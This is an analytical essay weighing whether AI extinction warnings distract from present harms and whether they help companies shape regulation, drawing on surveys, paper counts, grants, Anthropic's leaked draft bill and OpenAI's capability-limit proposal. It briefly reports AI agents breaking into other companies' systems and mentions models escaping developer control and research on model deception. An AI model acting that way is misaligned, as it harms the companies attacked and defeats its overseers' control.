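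Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can still check the paper's evidence, but part of it is out of date, because a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, the law on the safety protocols of large AI developers. The formal version of the claim is also too easy to refute, because it asserts four effects together. Talk of extinction could distract through only one of them, or in a way not listed, such as by leading doctoral students to choose different topics.

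Calling the warnings a "distraction" also implies a judgement about what deserves attention. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, shifting attention towards it corrects a mistake, but if the chance is negligible, any attention to it is wasted, even if ethics research loses no funding. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues rely on, concluded that the two sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are. Evidence can still show whether the warnings shifted attention.

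### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

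Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI can cause each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the researchers could not rule out chance for the 0.12 increase after correcting for the number of tests. Even people who had just read about extinction rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe.

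One result from the second experiment fits the distraction claim. The catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less grave to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, but the paper's title is still slightly stronger than its data. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

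Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 had accused others of using long-term concerns to divert attention, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, quotes him saying that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. A commenter there pointed out that the experiments do not show whether, conversely, stories about present harms make people less worried about extinction.

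The main limitation is that participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas editors have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. Participants also read only five headlines, once, and the control group had already lived through a year of public warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, says the result counts against the idea that extinction warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

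Grunewald looked at behaviour outside an experiment, comparing Google searches for 14 topics before and after the warnings of spring 2023. The topics were four subjects such as algorithmic bias, five ethics advocates and five organisations. Interest in most of them stayed the same or rose. Interest in AI as a whole was also growing, so he used a statistical model to estimate the separate effect of interest in existential risk. For ten of the 14 topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Emily Bender and for Joy Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for copyright and, very slightly, for AI ethics.

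The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false. A copyright court case, for example, could raise searches for copyright in a week with no news about extinction. He also found that Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. All three were publicly rejecting the warnings, so some of the new followers may have followed them for the dispute rather than for news of wrongful arrests or wage theft.

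A more recent study suggests that extinction does not hold the public's attention very well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

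Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Search data to the autumn of 2025 showed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the two open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero only in late August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

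This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people any of them would persuade. Each theme also had only three messages. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the same could have happened to existential risk. Still, the researchers do not seem to have wanted this result. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, and they want campaigners to use concerns about jobs and children to build support for rules against the most severe risks. If safety groups take that advice, they will draw more attention to present harms, though ethics scholars may object to treating those harms as a means to another end.

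In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced a podcast episode, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), by saying that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This was an impression, given without data, and September's warnings made it out of date. Still, a subject that people drop so easily is unlikely to have kept them from thinking about their jobs for three years. Talk of extinction has probably distracted ordinary people from worrying about present harms only a little, if at all.

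### Research

Distraction is more plausible in research, where time and conference places are limited. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) analyzed 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue.

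| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |
| Neither safety nor ethics | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety, which overtook AI ethics in 2025, has become the dominant way of assessing AI, and that its definition of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, six of them only incidentally, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

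This result comes partly from how the classes were defined. Each paper could belong to only one class, and under the instructions, work on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. A paper about racist output would therefore usually count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes the finding "partly true by construction". They offer three further measures that they consider independent of the labels, but one of these, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because the same instructions determined which papers counted as safety papers.

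A better measure is the vocabulary researchers use. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This matters most when safety work causes the harm, because a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could miss a fault in the field's own methods. For example, several studies found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, disadvantage speakers of African American English, but the papers presented this as ethics research.

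The definition of safety also affects the growth rate. Silva and Oduro used a narrow one, close to that of the leading AI companies, and classified general work on robustness separately. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety, which made their safety category larger. With that broader definition, safety would probably have started from a higher share in 2020 and grown less steeply. The language model's labels are another source of error, though a second model mostly agreed with them and one author reviewed the cases where the two differed.

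Even if every label is correct, safety's growing share does not prove that it displaced ethics. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose. Safety gained its share from the large body of work that is neither ethics nor safety. Research on race grew about as fast as ethics research. But at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025, which is consistent with displacement. Ethics might also have grown faster if talented students had not chosen safety. Testing that would require following individual researchers to see whether those who took up safety had worked on ethics before, or would otherwise have done so.

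It is also doubtful that talk of extinction caused the growth. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72 percent of the safety papers. Companies that sell chatbots need to know how users can trick their products, whether or not anyone fears extinction. Only 28 papers in six years (1.3 percent) were about controlling AI systems, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The fastest growth, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, followed the pause letter, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT.

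Safety researchers may write more about catastrophe on forums and company blogs, which the study does not cover. According to its data, peer-reviewed safety research has grown quickly but given little attention to race. That is a serious criticism of the field, but it is separate from the charge that safety has taken researchers away from ethics.

### Funding

Grunewald examined grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than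 $200 million to efforts focused on AI's current harms, without saying over what period.

These figures make a sudden loss of money very unlikely, at least for the best-known groups, but they cannot rule out a slower loss. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have approved some of these grants before the warnings had any influence. Two foundations and three recipients are also a small sample, and well-known organisations are the last to suffer when money becomes scarce. Grunewald, who says he is closer to the safety side, acknowledges that moderately bad effects could still come later.

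Newer figures mainly cover safety funding. The safety funder Coefficient Giving alone has granted about as much since January 2024 as the ten philanthropies together pledged for present harms. The comparison is rough because the grants have already been made, while the pledge has no deadline. Even a large gap would not show that talk of extinction diverts money from present harms, because the donors might not have spent it on those harms otherwise. Many donors to safety came to AI through effective altruism because they feared a catastrophe, and without that fear they might have paid for malaria nets.

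University and government money is a better place to look for diversion, because a public research agency with one budget for "trustworthy AI" has to choose between the two kinds of research. Ethics scholars could support their claim by finding a programme that used to fund research on discrimination and now funds tests for dangerous capabilities. So far, it has not been shown that talk of extinction diverts funding from present harms, and the early grants are weak evidence against it.

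### Policy

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Grunewald reasoned that if the warnings had crowded out other concerns, the order would have left them out. But it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Narayanan cites the order as a case of the two camps benefiting from each other without cooperating. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it shows how one administration divided its attention, not what protections Americans have now.

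The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but thought that an international meeting would naturally choose global dangers, as climate summits do.

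According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee still thought nobody could rule out catastrophe. The paper argues that both sets of priorities overlook people in the global South, where misinformation had already done damage in countries such as Kenya before chatbots arrived.

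The warnings have had their clearest effect on company policy. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify which dangerous model abilities would require them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro found that these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Most would not require a company to act if a model disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which includes discriminatory outcomes.

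Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks influence which tests people build, and therefore which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. It is also uncertain whether companies unconcerned about extinction would have written frameworks about discrimination, or none at all. Discrimination in hiring and housing is already illegal in many countries, but no law covered models that escape their operators' control, so a voluntary framework could reasonably start with that gap. The critics worry that a company will then treat whatever its framework omits as unimportant.

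The LessWrong post that quotes Narayanan claims the opposite effect, that conservative hostility to AI ethics has made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that people who fear extinction struggle to get a hearing. The post gives no data for this. If the claim is right, each camp can lose influence because politicians confuse it with the other, even when they are not competing for the same attention.

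The warnings of September 2026 increased the pressure on legislators. Biddle (2026) mentions a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development. The kill-switch bill dates from July, just after AI agents broke into another company's systems, so it was a response to a real incident as well as to fears about the future. A halt to development would also slow the spread of software that misidentifies suspects or underpays workers, though it would not affect systems already in use.

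### Military uses of AI

Biddle's article, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, gives an example of a danger that people overlooked. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle complains that technologists, politicians and journalists were too absorbed in rogue AI to take much notice.

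The incident is a strong argument for paying attention to military AI, but it is weak evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Biddle argues that a war between nuclear powers could have ended humanity, so someone who worries about extinction has good reason to care about the incident. To show that the warnings reduced coverage of it, one would need to compare that coverage with coverage of similar military near-misses in months with fewer warnings.

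Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, has a different explanation for why the public knows so little. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, which Shoker wrote during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, argues that companies keep their rules on military use vague so that their leaders can change course. OpenAI prohibited all military use in 2021, then replaced the ban in 2024 with language that was "light on specifics". When its models were included in a trial of drone swarms, a spokesperson said the trial would have to comply with OpenAI's policy. Shoker thinks readers could interpret that policy as allowing or forbidding this use, depending on whether software that turns spoken commands into digital instructions counts as part of a weapon.

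Outsiders have trouble seeing how AI is used in war because language models are hard to interpret, defence agencies keep secrets and war zones are full of disinformation. Shoker does not blame talk of extinction for this. The dispute with Anthropic, a company well known for its warnings, had brought a hidden subject, military AI, to public attention. Shoker expected the hard part to be "paying attention after this story leaves the news cycle". Companies and governments control most of the facts, so coverage of military AI can end simply because journalists have nothing new to report.

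Other critics do hold the safety community responsible. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* says that the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on military systems, which it considers arguably the most dangerous use of AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this is no longer true of everyone, although Shoker notes that the company's demands on autonomous weapons merely matched existing US policy. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the more serious accusation that industry laboratories and safety organisations have used speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race to replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods. It argues that this lets militaries adopt AI sooner and with lower standards.

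If that is correct, the warnings could lower the standards for putting AI systems into service, as well as take up attention. An official who believes that whoever first builds superintelligence will rule the world has a reason to deploy an unreliable system before a rival does. But officials can fear falling behind a rival without believing that AI could cause extinction, and armies have raced to adopt weapons that nobody expected to escape human control. Showing that the warnings lowered the standards would take evidence from procurement decisions, such as officials waiving a test and citing the race to superintelligence as the reason.

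The evidence on policy is therefore mixed. Legislators have continued to work on present harms, while the 2023 summit and the companies' frameworks prioritized catastrophic risks. Secrecy so far explains the public neglect of military AI better than talk of extinction does.

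## Whether warnings help companies shape regulation

When legislators act on a company's warning, the law they pass may restrain the company or protect it. Critics who make the capture claim expect the law to protect the company, and some think companies issue warnings for that purpose.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline. The United States does not yet have a comparable AI regulator for companies to take over. Carney (2026) therefore rejects the term in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business is already "the father of the regulations". The capture claim applies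 whether companies take over a regulator or shape the rules from the start, since it concerns who benefits from the rules.

### What the record should show

If the claim is right, companies that warn of catastrophe should favour rules that burden their rivals more, and oppose rules that bind the companies themselves. The warnings should also make it easier to get the rules they want. A request for regulation is weak evidence for the claim by itself, because a sincere company might make one too.

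A law that exempts small companies can still favor the largest companies over medium-sized ones. For example, a law might apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cost each of them $20 million a year. A company just above the threshold would then spend about 4 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent.

Governments may respond to warnings by passing no rules, rules that favour the leading companies, or rules that constrain them. The first two outcomes call for opposite tactics, though critics sometimes treat them as the same victory for the industry. A company that wants licensing rules to protect it from competitors has a reason to frighten legislators, while one that wants no rules would do better to reassure them.

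### Ng and Hinton in 2023

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and taught Sam Altman at Stanford, said in the *Australian Financial Review* that the largest firms wanted to provoke tough rules by spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct", Business Insider reported. According to 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*, Ng thought that these companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and that their fearmongering had led to proposals for licensing. Licensing could especially burden open-source developers, who cannot control what people do with a model after its release.

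Hinton replied on X that Ng was describing a conspiracy theory, and that his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the threat did not fit it. SiliconANGLE (2023) also quotes a reply from Elon Musk, whose own AI company was a few months old. Musk said the risk came from supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

Yann LeCun sided with Ng but made a different argument. According to Business Insider, he told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. The disagreement was fairly new. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat, Hinton and LeCun had both defended deep learning against critics who said it had "hit a wall".

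Hinton's departure is good evidence of his sincerity, but it is weak evidence of what Google's or OpenAI's lobbyists wanted. It also doesn't refute LeCun's argument, because a sincere professor can help a company without meaning to. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. To find out whether AI companies are acting like the bootleggers, one has to look at what they lobbied for.

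### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's early record fits the claim fairly well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the company once openly advocated licences for frontier models, the most advanced systems of their time. Ng feared this kind of rule, and OpenAI was well placed to obtain a licence.

*Time* magazine reported in June 2023, however, that OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials for lighter rules in 2022, while they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk" in themselves. The high-risk category carries strict duties and covers uses such as hiring and policing, where ethics scholars have documented harm. A critic could say that OpenAI welcomed rules on future dangers while resisting rules on present ones. But the company's argument was defensible, since an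 employer who uses a language model to rank applicants is arguably the right party to hold responsible. OpenAI also made the argument before the extinction warnings of 2023, so those warnings could not have been a cover for it at the time.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, offered a clearer test. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most startups. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and said Congress should handle the matter. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including weaker state powers to act before harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Musk supported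 the bill. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

| Company | Did its head sign the 2023 extinction statement? | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Cautious support after amendments | Support |
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposition | No public support before it passed |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind did | Objections | No public support before it passed |
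| Meta | No | Objections | No public support before it passed |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the capture claim, because the bill would have regulated OpenAI and not its smallest rivals. But Meta, whose leaders had not warned of extinction, also opposed the bill, so an ordinary dislike of regulation explains both companies' positions.

Anthropic's support for SB 53, the law that makes large developers publish safety protocols, is only modest evidence against the claim. Anthropic already published such protocols, so the law required little change from it. The law also put little burden on its rivals. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a cursory framework, despite Musk's frequent warnings about superintelligence.

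The law professor Zephyr Teachout sees a more consistent pattern. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that the companies warning about AI risks have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. She adds that AI companies have pushed for a federal moratorium on state enforcement. This does not describe every company. In June 2025, Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

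The request for immunity from collusion laws is harder to interpret. If competing companies agree to slow down, they restrict supply, which competition law normally forbids because it can raise prices. A cartel would want immunity, but so would companies that sincerely hoped to pause together. The terms of the agreement could help distinguish the two, because a cartel would work poorly if outsiders supervised it and newcomers were free to compete.

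### Campaign money on both sides

Industry money also pays for attacks on the people who issue warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. These American political groups, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic. One group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. David Sacks, whose dispute with Anthropic's Jack Clark had made the regulatory capture claim famous, later launched his own super PAC.

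Meta and OpenAI would have little reason to back campaigns against people who warn of extinction if those warnings reliably brought the leading companies helpful laws. The spending is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear to obtain regulation. OpenAI's position is particularly awkward because Altman gives such warnings himself.

The narrower charge against Anthropic has not been refuted. Its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A law that requires expensive safety work could help Anthropic if the company has already paid for that work and its rivals have not. Anthropic says effective governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

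Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, told the Inquirer that safety advocates do not warn about AI in order to help the companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. LeCun has a similar worry, but he fears the stricter rules that Kokotajlo wants.

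### Danger as a liability

Anthropic's publicity about its own models also brought it trouble. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber attack and defence. Officials in Washington who had dismissed the risks then began to discuss licences, and the White House ordered a voluntary programme for testing models before release. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, credits the announcement with this shift.

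On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, Anthropic had to end all public access to the model. A company using fear to get favourable treatment would hardly have wanted this result, though it may have misjudged how officials would react.

Bullock thought the episode showed the need for a proper law. The best proposal he had seen was the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its rules on catastrophic risk would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. Auditors would have needed a licence, and federal officials could have set minimum standards for their work.

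Bullock nevertheless opposed passing the draft as written. One clause would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", feared that courts would read this clause broadly and strike down more than the few state laws on catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised parts of the draft but also rejected the clause. By mid-June, industry, civil society and labour groups had all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

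### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is better evidence of what the company wanted than its public essays are, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators rather than customers or voters.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the laboratories' models. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

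The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Wrongful arrests or discrimination in hiring would not qualify, however many people they affected.

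The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

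The draft bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law.

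Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July using parts of their earlier proposal. He found Anthropic's draft weaker, mainly because evaluators could certify themselves and because models would be so hard to block. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. He thought the draft had better provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

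The rules for evaluators matter because companies would choose their own evaluators. A company in a hurry has a reason to hire one that charges less and finds fewer faults. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Others think competition could work under stricter conditions. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for a "competitive market of independent verifiers", but wanted the verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

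### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics that weekend, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him. He said the company had turned its published policy ideas into legal language because congressional offices had asked what that would look like. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing down, were too new.

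He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. The draft already preserved liability under state common law. But he said some members of Congress would not support a bill without some limit on state or federal regulation. He said the government needed to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, but that such a great power also needed safeguards against abuse. He said the draft had taken its thresholds for death and damage from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

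Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse the power to block a model, but thought the government should still be able to block it first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino had compared the procedure with those for workplace safety and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He also pointed out that the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory would probably be an evaluator the laboratory had picked.

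The draft supports part of the capture claim. Anthropic publicly warned of imminent catastrophe and privately proposed limits on the government's power to prevent one. The June export ban may explain the proposal, and Hashim himself describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. But protection from an unpredictable government is still a business interest. If Amodei's prediction for the next six to 12 months is right, slow court proceedings could be a serious danger.

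The draft fits less well with the idea that Anthropic wants to cripple its competitors, because it favoured leading companies as a group over regulators. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had the same protection from state laws and the same right to a hearing before a block. Nothing in the terms that Stanciuc and Hashim describe would have kept startups out of the market.

The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's bill came from people who fear catastrophe themselves. Hashim's article appeared in Transformer, which gets most of its money from the philanthropy of Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. If safety advocates existed to serve Anthropic, they would have welcomed the bill or kept quiet. Earlier that month, Bengio had told Transformer that people who prioritise safety should leave the frontier companies. Critics who treat safety advocates and AI companies as one interest group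 overlook these disputes. A movement that criticises companies can still help them, for instance by making legislators focus on the kinds of catastrophe that companies prefer to discuss.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has done little so far. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills passed through committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of them law, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

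| Proposal | Who would examine models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overrides some of them |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | By using a new blocking power | Leaves them in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing approval before release | Leaves them in force |
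| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking release or ordering a halt | Leaves them in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

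Some of these rules could still favour the leading companies. The MONITOR Act was proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, not a company, but it would create the kind of licence that Ng warned about in 2023. A large company with products already on sale can wait six months for approval more easily than a startup whose first model is its only source of income. The effect would depend on how much the licence costs, how long approval takes and how large a model must be to need one. The SAFE AI Act seems less likely to favour the leading companies, since those with the most widely used models would probably face the most claims for damages.

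Anthropic's draft and the December bills also give some evidence on whether warnings help companies get the regulation they want. In October Anthropic proposed overriding state laws. The three December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". If the warnings contributed to that shift, they made it harder for companies to get a lenient federal law. The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Legislators may also still weaken the bills before any vote.

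The White House has acted without Congress. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety advocates who attacked Anthropic's draft could agree with both points.

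### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one.

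They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

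Such a limit would bind the most advanced companies first and give others time to catch up, so a leading company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to propose it. The choice of measure could still favour some companies, since a limit on perplexity would constrain a company that improves its models mainly through reinforcement learning less than a company that relies on better text prediction. Kaplan's objection may be correct, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

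OpenAI's position on the SAFE AI Act would be a better test than its own proposal. The Act would give the government power to limit the growth of capabilities, so OpenAI could not choose how that growth is measured or relax the limits when they became expensive.

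## How past warnings and past dismissals have held up

Strict rules for AI are justified only if the technology is roughly as dangerous as the warnings suggest, and critics say the warnings are exaggerated. One way to test that claim is to compare both sides' past statements with what happened next.

The comparison is not always fair. A warning can prompt precautions that prevent the harm, and then look foolish afterwards. Many people who give warnings say only that something "could" happen, and skeptics often say AI cannot do something without specifying whether they mean now or ever. Warnings about a particular model are easier to check, because outsiders eventually get to use it. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a model and held it back from the public because of the harm it might do. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's announcement.

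### GPT-2

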